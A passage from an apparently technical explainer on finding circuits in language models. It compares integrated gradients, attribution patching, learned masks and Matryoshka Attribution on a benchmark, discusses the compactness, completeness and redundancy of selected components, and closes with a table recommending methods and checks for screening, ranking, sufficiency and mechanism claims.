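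They therefore add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale gives small circuits much more weight, and counting prompts gives no credit for exaggerated preferences. For circuits made of connections, as in the leaderboard result, integrated gradients averaged 0.93 on validation data and the standard version of Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often raised Matryoshka Attribution's average to 0.92. The leaderboard's best method is therefore not clearly better at finding small circuits that work.

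Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the components. The first column of the table shows the average performance ratio over 12 combinations of task and model, and the second shows the average over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Heads and whole neuron layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative × difference in activation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.3 | 1.5 |
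| Derivative at one random point on the path | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Exact replacement, one component at a time | 1.2 | – |
| Ordinary learned mask | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.1 | 6.2 |

For single neurons, integrated gradients were no better than the derivative at one point, but for larger components they were much better. Good and bad methods differed mainly on whole neuron layers. This fits the earlier results on attribution patching, which did much better on single neurons than on whole layers.

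The method in the third row is useful in practice. Instead of taking ten steps for each input, it takes the derivative at a single random point between the two prompts and relies on averaging over inputs. This needs only one backward pass per input and performed no worse in these tests.

### An explanation or one workable subset

Training a mask to preserve an output is a direct search for a sufficient set. If the set is also sufficient on new data, the training has worked, but other sets may work just as well. For the two redundant units of the previous section, each with an activation of 1, masks of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a loss of zero, so the training objective does not favour any of them.

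Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that, for ordinary models, the benchmark has no automatic measure of completeness, meaning whether a circuit includes everything that contributes. A fall in performance after removing the circuit doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because removing only part of it may have the same effect. Their small model with a known circuit avoids this problem, but it has only six layers and a mechanism that its makers chose.

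High performance ratios can be evidence against an explanation. The average distance between the curve and f = 1 is at least the difference between the curve's average and 1. Circuits with an average ratio of 5.6 are therefore at an average distance of at least 4.6 from the model's behaviour, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The high-ratio circuits probably leave out components that suppress the right answer. This is a useful finding about the model, but a full explanation of its behaviour would have to include those components. A loss that penalises any departure from the model's output would be better for finding such an explanation.

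Some evidence suggests that the subsets selected by learned masks are not arbitrary. When Arora and colleagues applied rankings from one task to another, subtraction and two other arithmetic tasks shared highly ranked attention heads that earlier work had also identified. They also trained ordinary masks separately at different sizes, and on average 90% to 97% of the components in a smaller mask were also in the larger one. This consistency makes it less likely that the selection is accidental, but training could also lead to the same one of several workable sets every time.

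A more demanding test is to train a second mask that is not allowed to use any of the first mask's components. If the second mask works equally well, the first set was only one of several that could do the job. If it fails, the first set contains something that the rest of the network can't easily replace, and exact interventions on the components in that set can show what each one does.

### Which method for which purpose

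| Purpose | Method | Check before relying on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: reduce many units to a few hundred candidates | Derivative × distance from the baseline. For whole layers, take the derivative at a random point on the path. | Remove a random sample of low-scoring units exactly. |
| Ranking: put units in order of their individual effects | Exact removal of the candidates. If there are too many, integrated gradients with about ten steps. | Compare the order and the sizes with exact removal on a sample, and test groups for redundancy. |
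| Claiming sufficiency: show that a set can produce the behaviour | A learned mask, or the top scorers from any method, with every other unit fully switched off | Use new data and random sets from the same layers. Check that the output matches the model's and doesn't exceed it. |
| Claiming a mechanism: show how the intact network produces the behaviour | No selection method is enough. Take candidates from at least two methods and intervene on them singly and in groups. | Predict the results of interventions that played no part in the selection, and look for a second set that works without the first. |
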